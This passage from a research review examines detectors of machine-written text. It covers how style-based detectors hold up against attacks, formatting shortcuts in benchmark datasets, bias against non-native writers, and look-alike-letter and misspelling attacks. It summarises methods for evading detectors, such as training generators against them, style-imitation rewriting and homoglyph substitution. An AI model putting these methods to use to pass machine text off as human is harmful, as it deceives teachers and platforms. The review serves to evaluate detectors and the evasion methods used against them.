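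A detector can resist current attacks if it uses a property of the text that those attacks leave unchanged. How long that protection lasts depends on why attackers have left the property alone. Changing it may make the text worse, or attackers may not have tried.

### Simple statistics

*Adversarial Robustness of Neural-Statistical Features in Detection of Generative Transformers* (Crothers, Japkowicz and colleagues, 2022) reports an early test of the idea. The team trained one simple classifier on ten statistics of a text, including two readability indices and how closely its word frequencies follow the usual pattern of human writing. They trained another on RoBERTa's 1,024-number summary of the text, and a third on both sets of features. They then attacked all three with TextFooler and DeepWordBug, which introduces small misspellings.

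| Features | Accuracy, no attack | After misspellings | After word substitution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistics | 70.5% | 68.0% | 59.5% |
| RoBERTa | 78.0% | 30.0% | 3.0% |
| Both | 81.0% | 74.5% | 58.5% |

Accuracy could fall far below 50% because the attacks made human texts look machine-written and machine texts look human. The statistics were less accurate than RoBERTa before the attacks but lost much less accuracy under them. Combining the two gave the best accuracy without an attack and kept most of it against misspellings. Against word substitution, the combination did no better than the statistics alone, and neither did much better than guessing.

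A readability index depends on average sentence length and the share of long words, so replacing a few words barely changes it. An attacker could easily change it by splitting or joining sentences, but neither program does that. The experiment therefore shows that these statistics resist two attacks designed for other targets. One result suggests that their resistance may be stronger than this. When TextFooler fooled the statistical classifier, the text lost more of its resemblance to human writing, on an automatic measure, than when it fooled the RoBERTa classifier.

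### Style representations

Later work uses writing style, which should be harder to edit than sentence length. People have habits of punctuation, word choice and syntax that persist across topics. A style representation is a list of numbers, or vector, that summarizes these habits. The network that produces it is trained on authorship verification, the task of deciding whether the same person wrote two texts.

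Rivera Soto, Koch and colleagues (2024), in *Few-Shot Detection of Machine-Generated Text using Style Representations*, trained such a network on Reddit comments by five million people. Training moves the vectors of two writing samples closer together if the same person wrote both, and further apart if different people did.

The network can also take a shortcut on this task by telling people apart by topic, for example if one always writes about football and another about cooking. The team therefore paired samples that the same person had written at different times, assuming that topics change while style persists. They also tested a network trained on harder pairs, in which one person writes about different topics or two people write about the same one.

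The training uses no labels for human and machine text, so accidental differences between the two classes in a benchmark, such as the double spaces in human arXiv abstracts, cannot influence it. Such differences can still affect detection later, because the detector compares texts with samples of machine text. If none of the samples have line breaks and the network records line breaks as part of style, a human text without them will look slightly more like the samples.

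To score a new text, the detector computes its style vector *u* and compares it with *v*, the combined vector of the known machine samples, using cosine similarity:

sim(*u*, *v*) = *u* · *v* / (|*u*| |*v*|)

The result is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. In an invented example with two numbers per vector, the machine samples have the vector (0.6, 0.8). A text at (0.8, 0.6) scores 0.96, and a text at (0.8, −0.6) scores 0. The detector flags any text that scores above the threshold.

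Rivera Soto and colleagues measured AUROC(1), the part of the AUROC at false-positive rates up to 1%, rescaled so that guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1. They classified short documents in groups of ten, each group from one source, written by people or by models such as ChatGPT and GPT-4. The style-based detector scored 0.958, although its network was trained only on human writing. The same method scored 0.716 when it used a representation of meaning instead of style, and OpenAI's GPT-2 detector scored 0.587.

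### StyleDetect under attack

In *Attacks on Machine-Text Detectors Retain Stylistic Fingerprints*, Rivera Soto, Chen and Andrews (2026) tested this detector, which they call StyleDetect, against a range of attacks on Reddit comments of 32 to 128 tokens. They gave it 100 comments that the generator wrote before any attack. If an attack changed the generator's style, the altered comments would no longer resemble those 100, and detection would fail.

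The team also built a control, SemDetect, which compares a text with the same 100 samples by meaning instead of style. The table gives AUROCs over all false-positive rates. The first three rows cover attacks that retrain the generator and show averages over three open models. The other rows cover attacks that rewrite finished text and use a different set of generators. DIPPER is a paraphrasing model built to evade detectors, and TinyStyler is a small model that rewrites text in another person's style.

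| Attack | Fast-DetectGPT | Binoculars | SemDetect | StyleDetect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.97 |
| Generator trained against Fast-DetectGPT | 0.35 | 0.34 | 0.66 | 0.96 |
| Generator trained against StyleDetect | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.96 |
| None (rewriting test) | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.98 |
| Paraphrasing by GPT-4o-mini | 0.59 | 0.68 | 0.75 | 0.99 |
| Paraphrasing by DIPPER | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.72 | 0.89 |
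| Rewriting by TinyStyler | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.69 | 0.87 |

Training a generator against Fast-DetectGPT reversed that detector's ranking, and Binoculars, which also measures predictability, also failed. StyleDetect lost one point, and training directly against it lowered its score by no more than that. This last result is the most surprising in the table, because Nicks and colleagues had found the same kind of training effective against several detectors.

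Rivera Soto and colleagues attribute this to the lack of a definite target. There are as many human styles as writers, so rewarding a model for being less machine-like does not lead it to any one of them. There may also be a simpler reason. Each training comparison is between two outputs of the same generator, and if both have the same machine style, comparing them gives little information about how to remove it.

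The control supports a narrower conclusion than the team draws. SemDetect scored well below StyleDetect except under one prompting attack, which raised it to 0.91, so 100 samples alone do not make a detector accurate. But training against Fast-DetectGPT also lowered SemDetect by only one point. This suggests that the attack changes predictability and little else, in which case many other features would have survived it as well as style did.

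Both probability-based detectors were also weak before any attack, probably because the comments are so short. The experiment provides little evidence of how StyleDetect compares with a strong detector on long essays.

### Why paraphrasing can leave a machine style

A paraphrase changes punctuation, syntax and word choice, and a follow-up paper, *Unsupervised Style Representation Learning for AI-Text Detection via Paraphrase Inversion* (Rivera Soto, Chen and Andrews, 2026), defines style as whatever a paraphrase changes. But when GPT-4o-mini paraphrases a comment by another chatbot, it replaces one machine style with a similar one, and StyleDetect's AUROC stays at 0.99.

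DIPPER and TinyStyler, which are rewriting tools rather than ordinary chatbots, lowered StyleDetect's AUROC to 0.89 and 0.87, respectively. Their rewriting also made the text easier for Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars to detect. Running both kinds of detector would therefore help against an attacker using either tool, though each extra detector adds its own false positives.

The earlier study from 2024 found that a style-based detector got worse as attackers paraphrased more of the machine text. The team recovered much of the loss by also paraphrasing the known samples and comparing each new text with both versions. This works only if the defender can guess roughly which kind of paraphraser the attacker uses.

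### The advantage of known samples

StyleDetect's developers acknowledge that the 100 samples give it information that Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars lack. This advantage does not undermine their test of whether the attacks erase a model's style, but it matters more to anyone choosing a detector. A teacher could collect samples by giving the assignment to a few chatbots, but would not know which one a student had used.

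StyleDetect works almost as well with samples from a model that didn't write the text, at least when the two models are similar. On text from Qwen3-14B, it had an AUROC(1) of 0.92 with samples from that model, 0.91 with samples from a smaller model in the same family and 0.88 with samples from another company's model, Mistral-Nemo. On Mistral-Nemo's own text, replacing its samples with Qwen's lowered the score from 0.81 to about 0.76. The team infers that modern chatbots largely share a style. However, all three models are small and open, so the largest commercial models could differ more.

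An AUROC(1) between 0.81 and 0.92 corresponds to an average TPR of about 62% to 84% at false-positive rates up to 1%. That is good for a short comment, but it is not near-perfect detection, even though the AUROCs are near 1.

The follow-up reduces the need for samples. Its network learns style by helping a language model turn a machine paraphrase back into the human original, without being told who wrote what. With five known samples, a detector using this network reached an AUROC(1) of 0.96, compared with 0.89 for the best earlier style representation and 0.69 for Binoculars. A further version, trained on labeled human and machine texts, needs no samples from the generator in question. It relies on machine texts being closer to one another in style than human texts are. Paraphrasing still lowered the performance of every sample-based method in the team's test, including the new one.

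### An attack on style itself

Rivera Soto and colleagues built an attack to test their explanation for why earlier ones had failed, rather than conclude that style is a safe basis for detection. If generators keep their style because "less machine-like" is too vague a goal, an attack that imitates a particular person should do better. Imitation alone had not been enough with TinyStyler, so the team trained a rewriting model both to match examples of one person's writing and to avoid detection.

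On single documents, the rewritten text evaded every detector tested, including StyleDetect. The attack was trained against a different detector, so its success did not depend on a weakness specific to one detector.

The rewrites lost some of the original meaning, averaging 0.86 on an automatic scale where 1 means identical, compared with 0.93 for plain paraphrasing by GPT-4o-mini and 0.78 for TinyStyler. They also copied the faults of the writing they imitated. One product review acquired misspellings, and one blog post came out entirely in capitals. Such faults would matter little to a seller of fake reviews, but a student might have to imitate a more careful writer. The attack needs samples of human writing and more computation than a single paraphrase, so some attackers can't use it for now.

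The result is a serious setback for the view that detectors should read what attacks leave unchanged. Style had survived the earlier attacks because they did not target it properly. An attacker can try to imitate any property a detector measures, and the closer the imitation, the lower the upper bound that Sadasivan and colleagues put on any detector's AUROC.

### Detection returns with more documents

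The same study found that the rewriting left small traces, which the detectors could find when they judged several documents from the same source together. The table shows the best result any detector achieved on blog posts by two newer open models. The last column gives the AUROC(1) under attack, converted to an average true-positive rate over false-positive rates up to 1%.

| Blog posts judged together | AUROC(1), no attack | AUROC(1), under attack | Average TPR, under attack |
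|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.91 | 0.59 | 18% |
| 5 | 1.00 | 0.87 | 74% |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 95% |
| 25 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 100% |

Detecting the attack in other kinds of text required more documents. With ten documents, the AUROC(1) under attack was only 0.68 on Reddit comments and 0.62 on Amazon reviews, which correspond to average TPRs of about 36% and 25%. In another test on Reddit, text from the attack became detectable only at about 50 comments, whereas text from a generator trained against Fast-DetectGPT became detectable with five. These figures are also optimistic for a defender, because the team picked the strongest detector for each number of documents after seeing the results.

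Slight differences add up over many documents, as Chakraborty and colleagues argued. Suppose a detector's scores average 40 for human documents and 50 for machine documents. In both groups, the scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 20, so the groups overlap heavily. If the documents are independent, the average score of *n* documents has a standard deviation of 20/√*n*, which shrinks as *n* grows, while the gap between the groups stays at 10.

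| Documents averaged | Standard deviation | Threshold for 1% FPR | Machine sources caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 86.5 | 3% |
| 25 | 4 | 49.3 | 57% |
| 100 | 2 | 44.7 | 99.6% |

Pooling documents makes any consistent difference easier to detect, whatever its cause. If an honest student's essays happen to average 50 on this detector, a single essay has a 3% chance of being flagged and a pool of 100 has a 99.6% chance, so more documents would make the university more confident in a false accusation.

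The experiment probably understates this danger. Its test collections contain one document per human author, such as 12,000 Reddit comments from 12,000 people, so each human pool seems to have mixed different writers. Mixing averages out personal habits that would remain in a pool from one person. A fair test of the detector for use in schools would pool each student's own work and count how many students it wrongly flags.

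### Where pooling is possible

Rivera Soto and colleagues recommend judging a source, such as an account, a publication or a student, instead of a single document. A platform that does this has to know which documents come from the same source, and someone posting fake reviews can post each one from a different account, using hundreds of accounts.

The documents in a pool must also come from the same source. In the invented example, suppose that a student wrote 20 of the 25 essays and a chatbot wrote the other five. The average score rises only from 40 to 42, and the chance of a flag is again about 3%. Even when a pool does get flagged, the score doesn't show which documents are machine-written, and a teacher needs to know that before changing a grade.

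A detector given a single essay can pool evidence only across its paragraphs, so the essay's length limits how much it can pool. The team tested this on 250 essays from Gehring and Paaßen's collection. When the attack rewrote each essay as a whole, the best detector's AUROC(1) was 0.79 on one paragraph and 1.00 on three. Against a variant of the attack better suited to long texts, it was 0.53 on one paragraph and only 0.74 on five. A score of 0.74 corresponds to catching slightly under half of the rewritten essays at false-positive rates up to 1%.

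## Do detectors in use rely on spurious features?

A dataset can contain a shortcut that no detector trained on it uses. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) found such a case in MNLI, the dataset of sentence pairs in which workers' habits gave away the answers. When the first sentence contained "always" or "every" and the second contained "never" or "no", the odds that the pair was labeled a contradiction were ten times higher than otherwise. But they found that neither BERT nor RoBERTa depended on this pattern after training on MNLI.

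Therefore, even when a dataset contains double spaces, showing that a detector uses them requires a test that changes only the spacing.

### A classifier that cannot read

Voznyuk and Grabovoy examined both datasets and detectors in October 2026. They looked for shortcuts in the data by training a logistic regression on 27 surface features, such as document length, average word length and the rates of commas, digits and line breaks. The features do not include which words a text contains, so the classifier cannot use topic or vocabulary. On ten sets of scientific abstracts, introductions and peer reviews, its macro-F1 ranged from 0.833 to 0.997.

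Four of the 27 features describe formatting: the rates of line breaks, repeated spaces, curly quotation marks and long dashes. The table shows the classifier's results on seven of the ten sets before and after the team made the formatting uniform.

| Collection | Macro-F1, all 27 features | Macro-F1, uniform formatting | AUROC, four formatting features only |
|---|---|---|---|
| SemEval 2024, arXiv abstracts | 0.997 | 0.729 | 0.997 |
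| M4, arXiv abstracts | 0.995 | 0.746 | 0.996 |
| COLING 2025, arXiv abstracts | 0.951 | 0.752 | 0.943 |
| M4, peer reviews | 0.959 | 0.954 | 0.822 |
| IDMGSP, introductions | 0.907 | 0.888 | 0.785 |
| GPABench2, computer science | 0.940 | 0.938 | 0.547 |
| CHEAT, abstracts | 0.833 | 0.831 | 0.519 |

Formatting matters a great deal in the arXiv sets and very little in the others because the human arXiv abstracts kept the line breaks from their source files. Those files follow an old convention of wrapping lines at about 80 characters.

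The classifier scored 0.997 on the SemEval abstracts, above the 0.975 accuracy of the contest's winner. The comparison is rough because the contest also covered other kinds of writing, but it makes the contest's results hard to interpret as a measure of how well anyone can recognize machine-written prose.

### Changing the format and nothing else

Voznyuk and Grabovoy built what they call format counterfactuals to find out whether detectors use the cue. A program first strips a machine-written abstract of its formatting, turning line breaks and repeated spaces into single spaces and curly quotes into straight ones. It then reformats the abstract with line lengths, double spaces, quotes and dashes at the rates measured in the human texts of the same collection. Another program deletes everything except letters and digits from both versions and confirms that the remaining text is identical.

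Any change to the layout might affect a detector's output, so the experiment needs a control. For this, the same program applies the format measured in the machine texts, which changes the abstract's layout without making it look more human.

Let *T* be the machine texts that the detector flagged correctly before any change, *D* its verdict, and θ_H and θ_M the human and machine formats. The Artifact Reliance Score (ARS) is the share of *T* that passes as human in the human format:

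ARS = (1/|*T*|) Σ_{*x* in *T*} 1[*D*(impose(*x*; θ_H)) = human]

The placebo score, ARS_placebo, is the same with θ_M in place of θ_H, and the net score is the difference:

ARS_net = ARS − ARS_placebo

The texts in *T* are not a random sample. A weak detector may catch mainly the abstracts whose layout already looks most machine-like, and the human format changes those the most. Voznyuk and Grabovoy therefore prefer a measure that covers all the machine texts, *M*, and uses the detector's score *s* instead of its verdict. They take the average drop in score under the human format and subtract the average drop under the placebo. The original score cancels out, which leaves

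Δ_net = (1/|*M*|) Σ_{*x* in *M*} [*s*(impose(*x*; θ_M)) − *s*(impose(*x*; θ_H))]

Suppose a detector flags 200 of 500 machine abstracts. The human format makes it miss 110 of those 200, and the placebo makes it miss 10, so ARS_net is 0.55 − 0.05 = 0.50. Δ_net instead measures the drop in average score across all 500 abstracts. If that average is 0.42 in the machine format and 0.20 in the human format, Δ_net is 0.22.

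### Results for three public detectors

The team tested the RoBERTa detector released with the HC3 question-and-answer dataset, OpenAI's GPT-2 detector, and RADAR, which its developers trained against a paraphraser. In the table, "reversed" is ARS_net as a percentage and "drop" is Δ_net.

| Collection | HC3 reversed | HC3 drop | GPT-2 reversed | GPT-2 drop | RADAR reversed | RADAR drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
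| SemEval 2024, arXiv | 45.3% | 0.200 | 34.3% | 0.137 | 17.7% | −0.006 |
| M4, arXiv | 57.9% | 0.267 | 23.0% | 0.121 | 5.4% | −0.019 |
| COLING 2025, arXiv | 42.3% | 0.207 | 34.7% | 0.138 | 11.5% | 0.013 |
| IDMGSP | −33.9% | −0.171 | −0.5% | −0.005 | 3.5% | 0.046 |
| CHEAT | −1.6% | −0.010 | 0.4% | 0.000 | 0.0% | 0.001 |

Reformatting the arXiv abstracts without changing a word reversed 42% to 58% of the HC3 detector's correct decisions, after subtracting the placebo's effect. The detector's average score fell by 0.20 to 0.27. The paper's abstract gives 20% to 27% as the share of decisions reversed, but these figures appear to be the drop in average score, mislabeled. OpenAI's detector relied less on formatting, but reformatting still reversed about a quarter to a third of its correct decisions.

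Voznyuk and Grabovoy slightly overstate their case when they conclude that RADAR does not rely on formatting at all. Its average score on the arXiv abstracts did not change, but 5% to 18% of its correct decisions flipped, so some scores must have fallen while others rose. The counts are small, since RADAR had caught only 113 of the 500 SemEval abstracts, and 17.7% of those is 20.

The IDMGSP result is the best evidence that the experiment measures what it is supposed to. In that collection, only machine texts have line breaks. If the arXiv results came from the selection of texts in *T*, the effect should have stayed positive, but it changed sign. Of the machine texts the HC3 detector had caught, 41.8% evaded it when given the machine format, and only 7.9% when given the human format. In CHEAT, where the two classes are formatted alike, changing the format had almost no effect.

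Line breaks lower the score, but their absence hardly raises it, so the error mostly benefits people who submit machine text. Giving human texts the machine format flipped at most 2% of correct decisions for any of the three detectors. A student whose essay loses its line breaks in a web form is therefore much less likely to be wrongly flagged by these detectors than by the idealized classifier in the earlier worked example.

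The experiment does not separate the effects of line breaks, spaces, quotes and dashes, because the program changes them all together, although line wrapping is the most likely cause. The developers had not trained any of the three detectors on these collections, so the detectors must have picked up the association elsewhere, but Voznyuk and Grabovoy did not trace its source.

### Tokenizers that discard the cue

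A network can use line breaks only if its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, preserves them. RoBERTa's tokenizer keeps line breaks and repeated spaces. The tokenizer of DeBERTa-v3, a newer but similar network, discards them, so the network receives the same tokens whether or not an abstract's lines are wrapped.

Voznyuk and Grabovoy fine-tuned both networks on each arXiv set and tested them on held-out abstracts from the same set. The table gives macro-F1.

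| Training and test set | 27 surface features | RoBERTa | DeBERTa-v3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| M4, arXiv | 0.995 | 0.996 | 0.687 |
| SemEval 2024, arXiv | 0.997 | 0.997 | 0.711 |
| COLING 2025, arXiv | 0.951 | 0.995 | 0.773 |

Most of RoBERTa's lead over DeBERTa probably comes from line breaks, because DeBERTa's results are close to what the surface classifier achieves once the formatting is uniform (0.729 to 0.752). The team acknowledges that a larger or better-tuned DeBERTa might have scored higher.

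RoBERTa had no advantage outside the arXiv sets. On each of the four collections unrelated to M4, its macro-F1 was 0.333, no better than giving every text the same label. Doughman and colleagues had seen the same collapse on IDMGSP but had not tested whether spacing caused it.

Voznyuk and Grabovoy tested this by making the formatting uniform before training. The average macro-F1 of the arXiv-trained detectors on the four unrelated collections rose from 0.333 to 0.652. The gain was largest for detectors trained on the COLING set (0.411) and smallest for those trained on M4 (0.197). In-domain results barely changed for detectors trained on GPABench2 or CHEAT, where the formatting was already alike in both classes. Uniform formatting also made no difference to DeBERTa, which could not detect the formatting.

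A detector with an F1 of 0.652 is still poor. Removing the shortcut let the network learn something about the prose, but not enough to be useful on other collections. Across all ten training sets, the gap between RoBERTa's score on the collection it was trained on and its score on other collections shrank from 0.320 to 0.216. Most of that reduction came from a fall of 0.074 in the first score, and only 0.030 came from better results on other collections.

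The team also tried a more elaborate remedy, which gave less weight to training texts that the surface classifier could label easily. On the arXiv sets, these were nearly all of the texts, so the detectors had almost nothing left to learn from and gave every text the same label.

### What the surface classifier predicts

Dataset builders could use the surface classifier as a quick, partial check before releasing a collection. The better the classifier did on a collection, the more of the HC3 detector's decisions flipped there when the formatting changed, with a rank correlation of 0.94 on a scale from −1 to 1.

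It did not predict which collections would produce detectors that fail elsewhere. Its correlation with the loss on other collections was −0.16, which is indistinguishable from zero and has the wrong sign. Voznyuk and Grabovoy report this as a negative result. It counts against a simple form of the accident view, which holds that easy shortcuts explain poor generalization. Shortcuts explain RoBERTa's collapse on the arXiv sets, but detectors trained on collections with clean formatting also do worse elsewhere, for other reasons. Neither correlation is precise, because there are only ten collections and six come from one family.

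### Looking inside a detector

Formatting is easy to test because a program can alter it without changing the words. To find out what else a detector uses, Dugan, McDougall and colleagues (2026) examined the internal workings of one in *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders*. They fine-tuned Gemma 2, a small open language model, as a detector. They then used a sparse autoencoder to convert the network's internal numbers into a much longer list in which nearly every entry is zero, so that each nonzero entry tends to represent one recognizable property of the text. Another language model described each entry in words. They kept the entries whose descriptions best predicted when they were nonzero, and built a simple classifier on those alone.

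They applied this to peer reviews for two machine learning conferences, and every classifier they trained was almost perfect on these reviews. The most influential entries were often tiny details.

| Property | Human reviews | Machine reviews | Points toward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double colon after a bold heading | 11 | 54,293 | machine |
| Opening square bracket in a list | 7 | 22,541 | machine |
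| The word "thorough" | 9,606 | 79,708 | machine |
| Closing parenthesis followed by a period | 45,779 | 30 | human |
| "I" at the start of a sentence | 78,205 | 10,209 | human |

Setting the double-colon entry to zero changed the logit by 0.67 on average, or about a factor of two in the odds. This is evidence that the classifier uses the entry, because its input was altered directly, although the change was made inside the network rather than in the text.

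The team also had a language model rewrite each document to remove one property at a time, and compared the change in the logit with the influence they had calculated for that property. The rank correlation was 0.69 to 0.81 for peer reviews but only 0.36 to 0.62 for the more varied COLING texts. A language model that rewrites a human review also leaves some of its own style in the text, which can raise the score by itself, a problem that Voznyuk and Grabovoy's test does not have.

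It is less clear which of these properties are spurious. Dugan and colleagues argue that a detector might fairly use a formatting pattern found in machine text across many contexts. That seems right for the double colons if GPT-4o produces them, but the 80-character lines came from the people who assembled the data. Even a pattern that the model does produce can be a bad basis for an accusation, because it may come from one prompt, may disappear in the next version of the model, and is easy for anyone to remove.

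Fine-tuning also seems to have made the network depend more on its training corpus. The fine-tuned detector had an F1 of 0.98 on COLING texts like those in training, but only 0.75 on the contest's official test set. A classifier built on Gemma's internal features from before the fine-tuning scored 0.91 and 0.92 on the same two sets. Its most influential feature responded to phrases such as "As an AI language model", which are a real but shallow sign of machine text.

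### Testing cues that consist of words

*UNMASK* automates the search for shortcuts without needing a predefined list of candidates. A language model reads unlabeled training examples and proposes patterns, each written as a short program that checks whether a text contains the pattern. The method keeps the patterns that are associated with a label in two separate parts of the data. It then checks whether the trained classifier assigns that label too often to texts that contain the pattern but have a different true label.

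For the patterns that remain, GPT-4o makes a small edit that removes the pattern but should preserve the correct label. The original program checks that the pattern is gone, and another language model checks the meaning. Ravuru and Srivastava count a pattern as a shortcut in use if removing it lowers the classifier's probability for the associated label by an average of more than three percentage points and the drop is statistically significant. Of 100 accepted edits they inspected, 94 kept the correct label.

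On MNLI, BERT used nine of the ten patterns that passed the statistical tests, and RoBERTa used six. Both networks had the same training data, so a single list of the dataset's shortcuts could not have described both correctly. Methods that used the discovered patterns to correct BERT raised its accuracy from about 52% to 65% on a test designed to defeat word-overlap shortcuts.

The result for film reviews was the opposite. In each of two collections, ten patterns correlated strongly with positive or negative labels, but BERT depended on none of the 13 that the team could test. Most of the patterns were words of praise or complaint. Replacing one without changing the opinion did not change BERT's classification, presumably because BERT had learned to recognize the opinion.

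Ravuru and Srivastava did not test detectors of machine-written text, and their method would have to change before it could be used on them. The method relies on GPT-4o to edit texts without changing their correct labels. A positive film review stays positive after such an edit, but a student's essay becomes partly machine-written, so a person or a fixed program would have to make the edits instead. The method also finds only shortcuts that fit in a short program, which probably excludes most features of style.

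### Features that reverse

A detector can rely on a property that does distinguish machine text and still fail badly when people use models differently. In *When Personalization Tricks Detectors*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) collected imitations of individual writers. For literature, they trained three small models on the works of seven authors, including Jane Austen and Mark Twain, and had the models continue passages. For blogs, they showed four large models a few of a blogger's posts and asked for another. The table compares detectors' AUROCs on these imitations with their AUROCs on M4, a general dataset.

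| Detector | ChatGPT, M4 | Claude 4, blogs | GPT-4o, blogs | Phi-4, literary | Qwen3-4B, literary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast-DetectGPT | 0.990 | 0.846 | 0.576 | 0.185 | 0.087 |
| Average log-probability | 0.938 | 0.723 | 0.417 | 0.309 | 0.092 |
| RoBERTa trained on M4 | 1.000 | 0.573 | 0.594 | 0.507 | 0.526 |

On Qwen's literary imitations, Fast-DetectGPT ranked the human text as more machine-like more than nine times out of ten. Gao and colleagues explain this with a feature whose meaning reverses. They represented each text by the internal numbers of GPT-2 and looked for a direction **w** along which machine and human texts differ one way in general writing and the other way in imitations. If **v**_G is the machine-minus-human difference for a pair of general texts, and **v**_S the same difference for a pair of personalized ones, they chose the **w** of length 1 that minimizes

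Σ (**w** · **v**_G)(**w** · **v**_S)

If machine texts lie 2 units above human ones in news and 3 units below them in literary imitations, the product of the two differences is −6. The direction with the lowest product therefore has the strongest reversal.

The team then tested whether detectors respond to it. They shuffled the words of texts to remove their meaning, then sorted the shuffled texts by their position along **w**. Six of the seven probability-based detectors separated the two ends, with average AUROCs above 0.6, and the seventh separated them in reverse. When the team sorted similarly shuffled texts along a perpendicular direction, every detector performed close to chance.

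The direction seems closely related to variety of wording. On a measure where higher scores mean more variety, general human text scored 10.0 and general machine text 6.6. In the personalized set, human text scored 12.0 and machine text 13.1. *Interpretable Predictability-Based AI Text Detection* (2026) also found that variety of vocabulary is not a universal marker of machine text. Many generators do produce text with low variety, so it is not an artifact of data collection, but it depends on how people use the generators.

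Personalization may not be the only cause of the reversals. The strongest ones came from small models retrained on one author's writing and sampled in a way that allows many unlikely words. That sampling would make text look human to Fast-DetectGPT regardless of which author it imitated. The large chatbots' blog posts caused fewer reversals.

The evidence that neural detectors rely on spurious features is also weaker. RoBERTa mostly fell to chance instead of reversing its judgments, and the shuffled-text test did not include it. Some of that fall could come from line breaks, since M4 contains the arXiv abstracts, where formatting alone is enough to separate human from machine text. Training RoBERTa on the literary imitations raised its AUROC to almost 1 on those texts, but only to 0.68 on the blogs.

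### Non-native writers

The best-known claim about a harmful feature concerns second-language writers. *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2023) tested seven detectors on essays from TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers, and on essays by American eighth-graders. The detectors were nearly perfect on the American essays but wrongly flagged more than half of the TOEFL essays. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025), a dissertation that includes the study, gives an average false-positive rate of 61% on 91 TOEFL essays. Of these, 18 were flagged by all seven detectors and 89 by at least one.

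The two groups of essays differed in topic and writers' age as well as language, so the comparison alone does not show what the detectors responded to. When Liang and colleagues had ChatGPT enrich the vocabulary of the TOEFL essays, the detectors falsely flagged them much less often. This result is persuasive because a chatbot's edits should have made the essays look more like machine text. Having ChatGPT simplify the American essays raised the number of flags, but that result is harder to interpret because ChatGPT's own style could have caused the rise.

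According to *The misclassification of autistic writing as AI-generated* (Chambers and Kelley, 2026), Turnitin, which sells a detector to universities, replied that its false-positive rates differed between native and non-native writers only in texts under its 300-word minimum. The results of later studies conflict.

*Style as a Confound* (Park, Jeong and Kim, 2026) compares 135,389 documents by non-native writers, mostly academic papers and application essays, before and after a professional editor corrected the English. The author and content stay the same within each pair and only the language changes, so the study avoids comparing different groups of people. About three quarters of the pairs date from 2018 to 2022.

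Detectors do not seem to simply penalize non-native English, because editing did not lower every false-positive rate. Among the older documents, MAGE, a neural detector, flagged fewer after editing (7.6% instead of 16.7%), and its score fell further the more the editor had changed. But Fast-DetectGPT flagged more (31.6% instead of 25.2%). Editing may make a text more predictable, which raises a probability-based score, while also removing features that MAGE associates with machine text. The amount of editing explained at most 4% of the variation in how far any detector's score moved, so the effect on a single paper is hard to predict.

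The study's false-positive rates, which ranged from 0% to 100% across 13 public detectors, deserve less weight because the team converted very different scores to one scale and applied one fixed threshold to all of them. OpenAI's GPT-2 detector flagged 93% of the unedited texts under this method. Voznyuk and Grabovoy found that it correctly classified more than 95% of human scientific texts, so the conversion probably explains much of the 93%. One of the study's three authors also works for the editing company that supplied the documents.

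Other results are mixed. Al Ali, Helcl and Libovický (2026), in *Different Time, Different Language*, tested three families of detectors on Czech and found no systematic bias against non-native speakers, whose writing was no more predictable than that of native speakers. Emi and Spero's Pangram flagged none of 91 English-test essays. Yet a 2026 review of medical education, *The impact of generative artificial intelligence tools on assessment equity*, reports median false-positive rates of 55.7% for non-native writers and 3.2% for native writers across six experimental studies. A median over several studies and tools is weak evidence about the detector a given university now uses. HEPI's *AI detectors and the fairness gap*, a commentary from a British higher education think tank, similarly concludes that error rates vary with the tool, the sample and the settings, and cites a study of 160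 genuine student assignments with no false positives.

The 2023 result was probably right about the detectors it tested, but it no longer supports a general claim that detectors flag most non-native writing. A low false-positive rate for one detector also doesn't show that other detectors have low rates.

Chambers and Kelley looked for a similar bias against autistic writers. OpenAI's GPT-2 detector flagged 1.9% of posts from Reddit forums for autistic people and 1.5% of posts from general forums. When they cut every post to 300 words, the rates were 1.7% and 1.2%. The forums differ in topic, and nobody verified who was autistic, so this is weak evidence of such a bias. A proper test would require something like the edited pairs, with the topic held constant.

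### Commercial detectors

None of these experiments tested a detector that schools pay for by changing its input while keeping the words the same. Chambers and Kelley note that companies rarely disclose the training data of proprietary models, so outsiders cannot search it for shortcuts either. Dugan and colleagues' method needs the network's weights, which companies do not release.

The format test needs neither, because a researcher with ordinary access to a commercial detector could submit pairs of texts that differ only in layout. The detector's verdicts are enough to calculate ARS, while Δ_net also requires its scores. A product that removes line breaks and repeated spaces before scoring would pass easily, and its makers could say so without revealing how it works. Pangram standardized the formatting of its own benchmark, so at least one company knows about the problem, but results on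 a benchmark with uniform formatting don't show how a detector reacts to formatting in the essays that customers submit.

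## Do the attacks survive text cleaning and a fair comparison with human writing?

Like layout changes, small changes to a text's characters or wording can shift a detector's score. A school can undo some of these changes before scoring an essay. Some also shift the scores of honest writers' texts, but researchers have often left such texts out of their tests.

### Look-alike letters, misspellings and DIPPER

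*Attacking Neural Text Detectors* (Wolff and Wolff, 2020) describes an early attack that replaced letters with look-alikes from another alphabet. This cut the share of GPT-2 texts that OpenAI's RoBERTa detector caught from 97.44% to 0.26%. Adding common misspellings to the same 5,000 texts instead cut it to 22.68%. Both attacks also worked on Grover, which gave its most confident "machine" rating to 19 of 20 texts before the look-alike attack and to 3 afterwards.

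Text that mixes two alphabets resembles neither human nor machine writing, yet the detector labeled it human. Wolff and Wolff inferred that the detector had learned what machine text looks like and classified everything else as human. Consistent with this, the altered texts were much further from ordinary machine text than human writing was when measured with a small version of GPT-2. The actual word ranked 14th on average among the model's guesses in machine text, 128th in human text, and 371st in machine text with look-alike letters. Wolff and Wolff expected that software could defend against look-alike letters, as web browsers do against misleading addresses, but that changes people also make in their own writing would be harder to counter.

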